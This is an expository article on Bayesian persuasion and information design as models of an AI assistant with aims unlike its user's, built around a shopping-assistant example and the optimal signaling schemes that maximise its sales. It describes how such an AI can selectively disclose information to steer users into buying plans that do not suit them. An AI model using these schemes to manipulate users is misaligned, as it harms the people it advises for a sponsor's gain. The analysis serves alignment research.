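# Bayesian persuasion and information design as models of AI influence on human decisions

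## The model of an informed AI and a person who decides

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of influence through information. One party has, or can obtain, information relevant to another party's decision, and chooses how much of it the other will learn. The second party reasons correctly about what she learns and does whatever is best for herself. Nobody pays her, threatens her or takes an option away. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the informed party can often still change her decision in its own favor, even when she knows that it selected the information to suit itself.

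The question now comes up wherever software gives advice. A video app has more data about the next clip than the viewer does, and a chat assistant may have much more information about a medicine or a subscription than the person asking. The company behind the software may also have aims that the user does not share. In the model, the AI is the sender, the informed party that chooses what the other will learn. The user is the receiver, who sees the message, updates her beliefs and acts.

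### The parts of the model

For example, a shopping assistant advises a user on a paid plan. The plan suits her with probability 0.3, and she can buy it or skip it. She gets a payoff of 1 if she buys a plan that suits her or skips one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The assistant gets 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't.

The state is the fact that matters for the decision and that the user does not know, which here is whether the plan suits her. Her prior is the probability she gives each state before the assistant tells her anything, which is 0.3 for "suits" and 0.7 for "does not suit". The user and the assistant each have a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of action and state. The user's payoff depends on both her action and the state, while the assistant's depends only on her action, so economists say the assistant has state-independent preferences. Without advice,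 the user skips the plan because skipping is right 70 percent of the time, so an assistant that stays silent gets a payoff of zero.

A message is what she sees on one occasion, say a "recommended" badge next to the plan. Behind it stands the signaling scheme, the rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Suppose the assistant shows the badge to 90 percent of the users whom the plan suits and to 20 percent of those whom it does not. A user who knows these two figures can work out her posterior, meaning her probability for each state after seeing the message, with Bayes' rule:

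P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

A suitable plan with a badge appears with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and an unsuitable plan with a badge appears with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Badges therefore appear 41 percent of the time, and a user who sees one should believe that the plan suits her with probability 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. If she sees no badge, the probability is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. She does better to buy when her posterior is above one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. Under this scheme, she therefore buys if and only if she sees a badge.

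The badge has this effect only because of the scheme. If the assistant put it on every plan, her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would keep skipping. Although a badge on an unsuitable plan would look like a lie in everyday speech, it isn't quite one in the model, because she knows how often unsuitable plans carry the badge and discounts it accordingly. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) separates persuasion from cheap talk on this point. In persuasion, the informed party controls which signals go out but cannot lie, whereas in cheap talk it can, because it makes no commitment and its messages are unverifiable and don't directly affect payoffs.

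### The order of moves

The moves come in a fixed order, which *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes for a retailer that recommends products to a consumer. With an AI as the sender, the order is as follows.

1. The AI, or the company that trains and deploys it, fixes a signaling scheme.
2. The user learns the scheme.
3. Chance draws the state according to the prior.
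4. The scheme produces a message for that state, and the user sees it.
5. The user updates her beliefs and acts, and both sides collect their payoffs.

Under commitment, the sender fixes the scheme before learning the state, the receiver knows the scheme, and the sender then follows it. *Information Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Morris (2019), uses this timing to distinguish the model from cheap talk, where the informed party picks its message after learning the state. This order matters because once the shopping assistant has data showing that the plan does not suit a particular user, its payoff is still higher if she sees the badge. Commitment prevents the assistant from departing from its scheme to show her the badge.

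A sender can commit to a scheme without ever knowing the state. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test of a certain accuracy without knowing what is wrong with the patient. For senders with limited knowledge, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as the most the sender could find out. A shopping assistant with incomplete data then still fits the model, and its scheme determines how much of what the data show reaches the user.

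### What the model assumes

The badge calculation assumed that the assistant and the user share a prior of 0.3. It also assumed that the assistant has a correct account of her preferences, so it can predict what she will do at any posterior. Real products often meet neither condition. Feng, Tang and Xu (2022) point out in *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* that a video platform often knows neither the interests nor the prior beliefs of its users, especially new ones. They study a platform that has to learn these things from who watches and who skips.

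The user is rational, meaning that she applies Bayes' rule without error and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This is hard for someone glancing at a badge, since she must know how often the assistant shows it in each state, remember her prior and calculate the updated probability.

Economists argue about the commitment assumption more than any other, and Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves call it strong. Feng and colleagues concede that a real platform may lack commitment, but add that it may keep one policy long enough for returning users to learn how useful its recommendations are.

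The AI also cannot change the user's options or payoffs. It cannot offer a discount, hide the "skip" button or make the plan suit her better. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the sender as influencing the receiver only through her beliefs, leaving her options and payoffs unchanged. This limits the model's use for studying persuasive AI, because it would not cover an assistant that slowly changed what the user wants without changing her beliefs about the plan.

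### Recommender systems and chat assistants

The same parts turn up in two kinds of product, with different degrees of fit.

| In the model | Recommender system | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The platform | The assistant, or the company that trained it |
| Receiver | The person scrolling | The person asking |
| State | How good or relevant this video is | The fact her decision turns on, such as which treatment works best |
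| Prior | What she expects of videos on this app | What she believed before she asked |
| Signaling scheme | The policy for how strongly to recommend | The rule for continuing any conversation |
| Message | A label, or a place in the "For You" feed | The reply, or the whole conversation |
| Action | Watch or skip | Buy, prescribe, or do neither |
| Sender's payoff | Views, or time on the app | Sales, or a sponsor's interests |

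Most of the recommender column follows a table of correspondences by Feng and colleagues, who treat labels such as Amazon's "Best Sellers" and Spotify's "Discover Weekly" as messages. In their basic version, the platform earns 1 if the user watches a video and 0 if she skips it, and she would skip it if she learned nothing about it. The problem therefore has the same structure as the shopping assistant's. A real platform chooses which video to show as well as how to recommend it, but they take the first choice as given, which is an important simplification. The conflict of interest can be ordinary. For example, Gradwohl and colleagues describe a retailer that earns more on high-margin products while its customers look for bargains.

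*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) has the closest model to a chat assistant. Its signaling scheme is a "conversation rule", which specifies how to continue any conversation from any point. Collina and colleagues interpret commitment as fixing a language model's weights (the numbers set by training) and deploying it. Unlike the basic model, theirs allows the exchange to run over many turns and the user to know things the AI does not, as a doctor may when she consults a medical model about a patient she has examined. In their example, the medical model favors better treatments, other things equal, but it also favors drugs from the company that built or sponsors it.

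*Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that when messages can be any text, writing out the full signaling scheme and computing exact posteriors become intractable. A user can learn what each of a badge's two values indicates, but a chat assistant may never give the same reply twice, so she has to judge from general experience how much a favorable answer should change her beliefs. Some decision aids fall between a badge and free text. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats an algorithm that picks out features of a case for a person to look at as a signaling scheme. The message has to be a subset of the case's actual features, which keeps the set of possible messages finite.

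### Where the model comes from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion predates the name. Between 1965 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied arms-control negotiations under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their reports circulated as hard-to-find typescripts until MIT Press published them in 1995. In *Reviews and Comments*, the mathematician Sylvain Sorin recalls that he came across the report numbers in 1978 and got copies of three of the reports only because he happened to meet someone who had them.

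According to Forges, one of Aumann and Maschler's main themes was that the American side would reveal its information by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run. Aumann and Maschler modeled this as an infinitely repeated game between two players, only one of whom knows which game they are playing. The other player draws conclusions from the informed player's moves, so the early moves work as signals. With these moves, the informed player can split the other's beliefs into any set of posteriors that average out to the prior. Game theorists call this the splitting lemma, and Bayesian persuasion also rests on it.

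The two settings differ over commitment. Aumann and Maschler's informed player already knows the state and cannot commit to a random rule for using that knowledge. Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote that the earlier work's focus on Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) implicitly allows for commitment. Forges disputes this, stressing that the designer in Bayesian persuasion chooses the experiment before knowing the state and can ensure that its results are reported faithfully.

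Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example involves a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and both start from a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. His best investigation leads the judge to convict 60 percent of the time, even though the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent. The shopping assistant example has the same structure and numbers, with a plan that suits the user in place of guilt and a purchase in place of conviction.

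Information design is a broader term than Bayesian persuasion and also covers cases where several people act and each person's payoff may depend on what the others do. For example, a fast road becomes slow when a navigation app sends every driver down it. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) explains the term by contrasting it with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies auctions and voting rules. An information designer chooses what the players know and takes the rules of the game as given, while a mechanism designer does the reverse. With one player and a better-informed designer, the problem reduces to Bayesian persuasion.

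Bergemann and Morris note in their 2019 survey that the designer need not exist. An analyst can imagine one to work out the best or worst outcome that any pattern of information could produce. This use may be more practical for AI than modeling a real designer, because an analyst can bound what an ideal persuader could achieve without showing that a given product is one.

### Why people who study AI took it up

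Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, give the plainest reason for applying the model to AI: an AI agent may know more than its user and have different incentives, which is the situation the model describes. In much research on misaligned AI, researchers place a language model in a scenario where it might mislead someone and record what it does. Yachbes and Tardos consider such tests important but note that they give no general guarantee about what a strategic holder of information will reveal. A theorem can give one, within its assumptions. In their version of the model, the user guesses a string of bits and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1. With a single bit that equals 1 with probability 0.3, this game is the same as the shopping assistant example.

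*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) bases its framework for studying the persuasive abilities of language models on Bayesian persuasion. One reason is that the theory defines persuasion as providing information strategically, and so identifies when an informed sender can shape a rational receiver's decision.

The idea has also met resistance. An economist new to AI alignment asked on an online alignment forum whether a model of a judge learning from a biased prosecutor could help people learn from AI while guarding against its persuasion. One reply was that developers, unlike the judge, choose the AI's objective and can simply penalize it for withholding anything. That is a fair answer when the developer and the user want the same thing, but the shopper did not write her assistant's objective. A harder objection to answer is that the model assumes the AI reports the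 state truthfully, when getting it to do so may be the larger problem. The model also needs a complete list of possible states in advance. Such a list is easy to write for a paid plan that either suits the user or doesn't, but it may be impossible for an open-ended conversation.

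## Finding the AI's best signaling scheme

Putting the badge on 90 percent of suitable plans and 20 percent of unsuitable ones is one possible scheme. The assistant could use any other pair of percentages, or more than two messages, so it has infinitely many schemes to choose from. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the search manageable by working with the beliefs a scheme produces instead of the scheme itself.

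### From schemes to posteriors

A message affects what the user does only through her posterior. A scheme that uses badges and one that uses star ratings lead to the same purchases if they produce the same posteriors with the same frequencies. Choosing a scheme therefore amounts to choosing a distribution of posteriors, which lists the possible beliefs and the share of users who end up with each.

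Only some spreads of posteriors are possible. With the 90/20 badge, 41 percent of users end up with a posterior of 0.27/0.41 and 59 percent with a posterior of 0.03/0.59, so the average posterior is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3, which is the prior. Under every scheme, the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior, because the suitable plans with and without a badge always add up to all the suitable plans. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility. If some of the assistant's messages raise a user's probability that the plan suits her, others must therefore lower it.

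By the splitting lemma, this is the only restriction. For any Bayes-plausible spread, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a formula for a scheme that produces it:

P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) / P(state)

This is Bayes' rule solved for the scheme. The right-hand side contains the target posterior, the share of users who will hold it, and the prior. Suppose the assistant wants some users to have a posterior of 0.7 and the rest 0.2. These must average to the prior of 0.3, so 20 percent of users must be at 0.7. The formula then has the assistant send the favorable message for 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.3, or 47 percent, of suitable plans and for 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.7, or 9 percent, of unsuitable ones. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the probabilities of all messages add up to one in each state, so the formula always gives a valid scheme.

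### The value function and its concave envelope

The value function gives the sender's expected payoff at each belief the receiver might hold, given that she then acts in her own interest. For the shopping assistant, with p as the user's probability that the plan suits her, it is a step:

v(p) = 0 if p is below 0.5, and v(p) = 1 if p is 0.5 or more

A scheme with two posteriors corresponds to two points on this graph, and its payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. Posteriors of 0.2 and 0.7 give the points (0.2, 0) and (0.7, 1). The line between them has a height of 0.2 at the prior of 0.3, which matches the 20 percent of users who buy. The assistant's best scheme is the one whose line is highest at 0.3. Moving the right end from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the line there, and moving the left end from 0.2 to 0 raises it further. The resulting line, from (0, 0) to (0.5,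 1), has a height of 0.6 at the prior, which is the highest any such line can reach.

Repeating the exercise for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope, the lowest concave function lying on or above the value function. (A function is concave if no line joining two points on its graph passes above the graph.) Here the envelope is 2p for p up to 0.5 and 1 above that. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the most a committed sender can get is always the envelope's height at the prior, so the sender gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope lies above the value function there. This method is called concavification.

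The formula converts the two posteriors into a scheme. Since 60 percent of users must end up with a posterior of 0.5, the assistant recommends a suitable plan with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and an unsuitable one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

| Scheme | Badge if the plan suits | Badge if it does not | Posterior with badge | Posterior without | Users who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
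| Silence | Never | Never | – | 0.3 | 0% |
| Full disclosure | Always | Never | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| The 90/20 badge | 90% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 41% |
| Best scheme | Always | 3/7, or 43% | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |

Under the best scheme, half of the buyers get a plan that doesn't suit them, and each buyer knew beforehand that there was a 50% chance of this.

### Recommendations and the linear program

A linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, gives the same answer without a graph. It only has to consider messages that each recommend one action. Suppose the assistant gives plans one to five stars and users buy at four or five. It could replace both ratings with "buy". The posterior after "buy" is a weighted average of the posteriors after four and five stars. Both are at least 0.5, so their average is too, and the user still buys. More generally, if an action is best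 for the user at several beliefs, it is also best at any average of them, because the expected payoff of each action is linear in her beliefs.

A scheme made of recommendations has to satisfy obedience, the condition that the user does best by following each recommendation she receives. Let x be the probability that the assistant recommends buying when the plan suits her, and y the probability that it does so when the plan does not. The assistant maximizes its sales,

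0.3x + 0.7y

subject to two obedience constraints:

- "Buy" must be worth following: 0.3x ≥ 0.7y
- "Skip" must be worth following: 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.3(1 − x)

Raising x increases sales and loosens both constraints, so x = 1. Raising y also increases sales, but the "buy" constraint limits y to 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. Sales are then 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, as before. The "skip" constraint holds strictly.

Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the general problem in this form, with one variable for each combination of a state and a recommended action. The sender maximizes

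Σ P(state) × P(recommend i | state) × sender's payoff from i in that state

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For every pair of actions i and j, obedience requires

Σ P(state) × P(recommend i | state) × (user's payoff from i − user's payoff from j) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over states only. Properly, each constraint compares payoffs at the user's posterior, which involves dividing by the probability of the recommendation. That probability is the same on both sides and cancels, which keeps the constraints linear.

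An example with more than two actions comes from Gradwohl and colleagues. A customer picks one of three products that she cannot tell apart. One pays the retailer 1 and her nothing, one is a bargain that pays her 1 and the retailer nothing, and the last is worthless to both. If the retailer stays silent, she picks at random and its expected payoff is 1/3. It can double this by recommending its own favorite two thirds of the time and the bargain one third of the time. Each of the three products then has a one in three chance of being the bargain, whichever one the retailer recommends, so she has no reason to deviate. (Gradwohl and colleagues print 1/3 as the payoff of the best scheme, but this must be a slip, since they say it beats silence.)

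The sender never needs more messages than there are actions, and *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) notes that, by the envelope argument, it never needs more messages than there are states either. A two-valued badge is therefore enough for the shopping assistant. In the model, a chat assistant that writes three paragraphs about the plan can achieve no more than one that answers "buy" or "skip". If long explanations do persuade people better, the reason must be something the basic model omits, such as what the user already knows or how she reasons.

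The reduction to recommendations also depends on the user choosing exactly her best action. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a receiver who may take any action that is close to best for her. Even with two actions and three states, a richer scheme can give the sender twice the utility of any scheme that only recommends single actions. With such a receiver, the sender has to plan for every action each message might lead to.

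### When the AI gains and what its best scheme looks like

If the value function is concave, it equals its concave envelope, so revealing nothing is optimal. If it is convex, spreading the user's beliefs further apart never hurts the sender, so full disclosure is optimal. The step function in the running example is neither concave nor convex, which is why partial disclosure is optimal there.

The shape can be smoother when an assistant faces many users who need different degrees of confidence before they buy. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) allows for this by letting the probability of acting rise gradually with the receiver's estimate. For example, if the share of users who buy at belief p were p², the assistant would sell to 9 percent of them by staying silent and 30 percent by disclosing everything. If the share were the square root of p, it would sell to about 55 percent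 by staying silent and still 30 percent by disclosing everything. An assistant with the same commercial aim in both markets would therefore tell users everything in the first and nothing in the second.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similarly sharp switch in an example about lobbying. A politician wants to set a policy equal to the socially best level, which she does not know. A lobbyist wants a policy that puts weight α on that level and weight 1 − α on a fixed, more extreme target, and he decides what kind of study to fund. The value function is a constant plus (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate. It is convex when α is above one half, so the lobbyist funds a fully revealing study, and concave when α is below one half, so he funds none. His choice does not depend on how extreme the target is, because the part of his loss that involves the target is the same whatever the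 politician learns.

The shopping assistant's best scheme also changes at a threshold. Suppose its developer trains it to value the sale of an unsuitable plan at b instead of 1, while a suitable sale still counts as 1. For any b above zero, the linear program has the same solution as before, with a badge on 3/7 of unsuitable plans. When b falls below zero, the best scheme jumps to full disclosure. Training the assistant to give slightly more weight to its users' interests would therefore not change what it tells them unless bad sales came to have negative value for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the sender's best scheme more or less informative.

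When the value function is too complicated to classify by shape, their Proposition 2 gives a test based on the sender's and receiver's preferences. The test is whether there is any information the sender would share, meaning a belief such that a sender who privately held it would prefer the receiver to act on it rather than on her prior. If no such belief exists, the sender cannot gain. If one exists, and the receiver prefers her default action to every alternative by some definite margin, the sender always gains.

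The margin matters in the running example because the user skips at 0.3 and would also skip at 0.25. The assistant can therefore lower most users' beliefs to 0.25 without changing their choice, and Bayes plausibility then allows it to raise the other 20 percent to 0.5, where they buy. With a finite number of actions, the margin is missing only at the rare priors where the receiver is exactly indifferent. Persuasion is therefore possible in nearly every such problem where the sender has anything it would want to reveal, although Kamenica and Gentzkow caution that the gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

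Two more of their propositions describe the beliefs that the best scheme produces. If the AI likes one action least in every state, a user who takes that action is certain that it is right for her. The 90/20 badge violates this rule, since a tenth of the suitable plans go without a badge. Giving those plans a badge would add buyers and make the badge more credible. Under the best scheme, "skip" is therefore always right, while "buy" is right half the time. A user who judged the assistant only by its advice against buying would be judging it by its most trustworthy messages.

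Under the best scheme, when the AI persuades the user, she is indifferent between the action it wants and another one. If she strictly preferred to buy after seeing a badge, the assistant could put the badge on a few more unsuitable plans and she would still buy. The 90/20 badge leaves her at 0.66, well above the 0.5 she needs, so the assistant could use it on more unsuitable plans. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general version (Proposition 5) covers every posterior at which the user still considers all states possible, apart from some special cases in which the sender is exactly indifferent. The indifference result can fail when the user has private information, because the AI then cannot tell exactly where her threshold lies.

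This makes the best scheme fragile. Suppose she needs a probability of 0.51 before she buys. An assistant that aims for 0.5 then sells nothing, because none of its messages raises her probability to 0.51. A sensible designer would leave a margin by aiming for, say, 0.52. An assistant that knows her threshold t sells to 0.3/t of users, so aiming for 0.52 instead of 0.5 lowers sales by only about two percentage points.

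### When there are many states

With two states, a belief is one number and the value function is a curve. With three, the value function is a surface, and with more it cannot be drawn. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a partial solution for problems where the sender's payoff depends only on the expected state, such as the expected quality of a product. They graph the payoff against that expectation, which works for any number of states. The envelope of this graph shows whether the sender gains, but it gives only an upper limit on how much.

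For example, suppose a product's quality for a user is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she buys if she expects at least 0.7. Her prior expectation is 0.5. The simple envelope is a line from (0, 0) to (0.7, 1), so its height at her prior is 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. To sell that much, the assistant would have to leave every user who doesn't buy expecting a quality of exactly zero, and hardly any products are that bad. The true maximum comes from a rule in Jia and colleagues, which groups together as many of the best cases as possible while keeping their average at the user's threshold. Qualities from 0.4 to 1 average 0.7, so the assistant recommends everything above 0.4 and sells to 60 percent of users.

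Price methods help prove that a candidate scheme is the best one. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, treat the states as raw materials and the prior as the sender's stock of them. Each posterior is a production process that uses up states in certain proportions and yields the value function's payoff. A wholesaler offers to buy each state at a set price, and the prices are high enough that no process earns more than its materials would sell for. The value of the whole stock at these prices is an upper limit on what any scheme can earn, so a scheme that reaches this limit must be optimal.

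In the running example, the right prices are 2 for "suits" and 0 for "does not suit". The stock is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6, which equals the assistant's sales under the 3/7 scheme, so that scheme is optimal. A suitable plan is worth two sales because the assistant can sell it and it adds enough credibility to the assistant's recommendations to sell one unsuitable plan. An additional unsuitable plan is worth nothing because the assistant already has more of them than it can sell.

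On the graph, these prices are the heights at p = 0 and p = 1 of the line that touches the envelope at the prior. An optimal scheme uses only posteriors where this line meets the value function, here 0 and 0.5. Dworczak and Kolotilin use the same reasoning to derive an exact test for full disclosure. They set each state's price to what the sender earns when the user is certain of that state. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if no posterior earns more than it costs at those prices. The shopping assistant fails the test because the prices would be 1 and 0, so a belief of 0.5 would cost 0.5 but earn 1.

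When a problem depends only on the expected state, one can put prices directly on expectations if the price function is convex and never below the sender's payoff. For the product of uncertain quality, a price that is zero up to 0.4 and then rises in a straight line through 1 at 0.7 meets both conditions. Its average over all qualities is 0.6, which confirms that 60 percent is the maximum. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) uses such price functions, introduced by Dworczak and Martini, to find what an intermediary should disclose. Suitable prices always exist when the number of states is finite, but may not exist when it is infinite. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that they exist even then if the value function has no infinitely steep parts.

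*Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the obedience constraints weights in the AI's objective. When the options look alike to the user in advance, as in the three-product example, the best scheme recommends, in every state, an option that maximizes the AI's payoff plus a fixed weight times the user's payoff. With a weight of zero, the AI would always recommend its own favorite, and with a very large weight it would always recommend hers. The best scheme uses the smallest weight that keeps her following the recommendations. For the three products the weight is 1, at which the favorite and the bargain tie, and the retailer breaks the tie two to one in its own favor. The weight comes entirely from the need to keep the user obedient, though an observer might take it as a sign that the AI partly cares about her.

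### How hard the calculation is

Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but the program here can be enormous. Suppose an assistant recommends one of 20 plans, each of which may be poor, fair or good for the user. A state specifies the quality of all 20 plans, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, states, and the program has 20 variables for each. Dughmi and Xu find that whether an AI can avoid writing out the full program depends on the prior.

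The problem is easiest when the options' qualities are independent and follow the same distribution. Dughmi and Xu illustrate this case with a financial adviser and two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only a moderate stock does well in the long run. The investor cares about the short run and the adviser about the long run. Revealing everything and revealing nothing each give the adviser an expected payoff of 1/3. The best scheme recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise picks at random, which raises the payoff to 5/9. For any number of such options, Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm that finds the best scheme in polynomial time, so its running time grows only as a power of the input size. The algorithm treats the options as bidders in an auction and a recommendation as the prize.

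They also give a simpler scheme that labels each option "high" or "low" without looking at the others. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible payoff if payoffs are not negative. Each of n options gets the "high" label with probability 1/n, so the chance that at least one option gets it is at least 63 percent. Separate systems that each have data on only one option could therefore achieve at least 63 percent of the payoff available to one system with all the data.

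That conclusion depends on the user picking one option and ignoring the rest. Jia and colleagues study a buyer whose payoff is the sum of several parts, with a separate source reporting on each. In their smallest example, there are two parts, each equally likely to contribute 1 or −2, and the buyer acts if she expects a total of at least zero. A designer whose scheme can depend on both parts can get her to act 75 percent of the time. With separate sources, she acts at most 60 percent of the time, and the gap is much larger in other examples.

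Persuasion becomes much harder to optimize when the options are independent but follow different distributions, as real products do. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's best expected payoff is then #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists do not expect fast algorithms for such problems. The proof uses options on which the sender's and receiver's interests are exactly opposed, plus one safe option. It shows that computing the best payoff would also solve a known #P-hard problem about sums of numbers with random signs. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an AI could produce the right message in each case without computing that payoff.

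Fast algorithms can also come close to the best scheme in some cases where finding it exactly is hard. Gradwohl and colleagues later found such algorithms for independent options. These secure a constant share of the best payoff, as long as every message must leave the user at least as well off as her best choice without advice. The share is 37.5 percent with only two messages and approaches 63 percent with many. They also extend the exact solution to other priors under which the options are interchangeable. But if the number of messages is limited and the prior is arbitrary, even securing a constant share is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is likely to exist.

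An AI often has no formula for the prior at all, only past cases. For this situation Dughmi and Xu propose a method that works on one user at a time:

1. Take the actual case and mix it at random into a large sample of other cases drawn from the prior.
2. Solve the linear program as if this sample were the whole world, with slightly relaxed obedience constraints.
3. Send the message that the solution assigns to the actual case.

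To the user, the actual case is equally likely to be any member of the sample, so if following a recommendation is nearly optimal for the sample, it is nearly optimal for her. The method gets the AI within any chosen error ε of its best payoff, and following the advice leaves the user at most ε worse off than her best alternative. The method runs in polynomial time, but the sample size in the proof is large. With two options, payoffs between −1 and 1, and an error of 0.1, it is about 45 million cases for every message sent.

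Dughmi and Xu show that a small loss of both payoff and obedience is unavoidable. In their example, a city wants a commuter to walk. She much prefers walking when it is sunny and slightly prefers driving when it rains. If it always rains, she should never follow advice to walk. But if the sun shines on, say, one day in 500 and her preference for driving in the rain is small enough, she does best to follow the city's advice even if it recommends walking every day. A system that has seen a few hundred days, all rainy, cannot tell which climate it is in. It may be giving advice she should reject if it recommends walking, but may lose nearly all of its payoff otherwise. The same problem arises for any fixed sample size if sunny days are rare enough. A similar example shows that no method can always achieve the full payoff with only slight disobedience.

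An AI that has to approximate will thus sometimes recommend actions that are slightly worse for the user than an alternative. Because the best scheme leaves the user indifferent, even a small error can make a perfectly rational user reject the advice. The approximation succeeds only with users who overlook small losses or trust the assistant a little more than they should. Where the AI has a good estimate of the prior, it can leave a margin for error, as the shopping assistant does by aiming for 0.52. These difficulties give users only limited protection, since a seller who cannot compute the best scheme may be satisfied with 63 percent of its payoff.

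Finding a good scheme is also harder when the AI is uncertain about the user. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) considers receivers whose payoffs depend on a type that the sender does not know, as when an assistant has no record of a customer's tastes. Even with two actions, finding a scheme that guarantees any constant share of the best payoff is NP-hard. If the user instead has private information about the state, the algorithm in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) takes time that doubles with each additional combination of a state and a private signal. Ten states and three possible private signals give 30 combinations, which multiply the running time by about a billion. As of July 2026, it was not known whether a fast algorithm exists for a user with only two actions.

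## How much the user gains or loses

Under its best scheme, the shopping assistant sells twice as many plans as it would under full disclosure. The user is worse off than under full disclosure, but no worse off than with no assistant.

### The floor under a rational user

Every user has a default action, the one she would take without any message. If she knows the signaling scheme and applies Bayes' rule correctly, no scheme can leave her worse off on average than her default:

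1. After each message, she takes the action with the highest expected payoff at her posterior. The default is still available, so her choice is worth at least as much to her as the default is at that posterior.
2. The expected payoff of a fixed action is linear in her beliefs, and her posteriors average to her prior. If she took the default after every message, she would therefore get, on average, exactly what she gets with no messages.
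3. Her actual choices are worth at least as much as that.

In *Revealed Persuasion*, Jakobsen (2024) credits David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s with the general result that information never lowers the value of a decision problem.

In the running example, the user gains nothing from the assistant's best scheme either. Skipping every plan is right 70 percent of the time. Under the best scheme, 30 of every 100 users are right to buy and 40 are right to skip, which is again 70. Full disclosure would make all 100 right, and the cruder 90/20 badge would make 83 right. Under the best scheme, a badge leaves the user exactly indifferent between buying and skipping, so she could ignore every badge and do equally well. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a firm designing a product trial can likewise extract all of the consumer's surplus through information alone.

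Of every 100 users, 30 lose by buying a plan that doesn't suit them, which they would have turned down without the assistant, and another 30 gain by buying a suitable plan they would otherwise have missed. These gains and losses cancel out because the example treats buying an unsuitable plan and missing a suitable one as equally bad.

The result also assumes that reading messages takes no effort. If looking for the badge takes any effort, a user who gains nothing from it is better off not looking, so the assistant has to let her gain enough to make up for the effort. She also has to judge in advance what the assistant is worth to her. Jakobsen shows that a receiver who believes the sender's preferences are closer to her own than they are will overvalue the interaction. A shopper who expected full disclosure would pay up to 0.3 for an assistant that is worth nothing to her. Users who update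 their beliefs wrongly can do worse than their default, and Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the reason.

The user is guaranteed only the payoff she would get with no information. If she already gains from the AI's advice, a second source of information can reduce that gain, because the AI may respond by disclosing less. Jakobsen proves that unless the two sides' preferences are identical or exactly opposed, this happens in some decisions. Under the same condition, she would be better off with fewer options in some decisions.

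A variant of the shopping example shows both effects. Suppose the plan has an even chance of suiting her, and she can also take a trial, which is worth 0.75 to her in either case. The AI gets 1 from a suitable sale, −1 from an unsuitable one, 0.6 from a trial and 0 if she skips. Under its best scheme, a third of the time the AI tells her that the plan definitely suits her. The rest of the time, its message lowers her estimate of the probability that the plan suits her to 0.25, where she is just willing to take the trial. Her expected payoff is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.75, or about 0.83.

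Now suppose she also reads an independent review that is right 75 percent of the time, and the AI cannot see the review's verdict. A bad review alone lowers her belief to 0.25, and any further discouragement would make her decline the trial. The AI's best response is therefore to say nothing, and her payoff falls to 0.75. If the company withdrew the trial instead, the AI would disclose everything and her payoff would rise to 1.

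### A ceiling on what a misaligned AI leaves her

Yachbes and Tardos ask how much a user can gain when the AI uses a scheme that is best for the AI. In their bit-guessing game, the user scores a point for each bit she guesses correctly, and the AI scores a point each time she guesses 1. R0 is the number of bits, out of n, that she expects to get right from the prior alone. If several schemes are equally good for the AI, Yachbes and Tardos assume that it uses the one that is best for the user.

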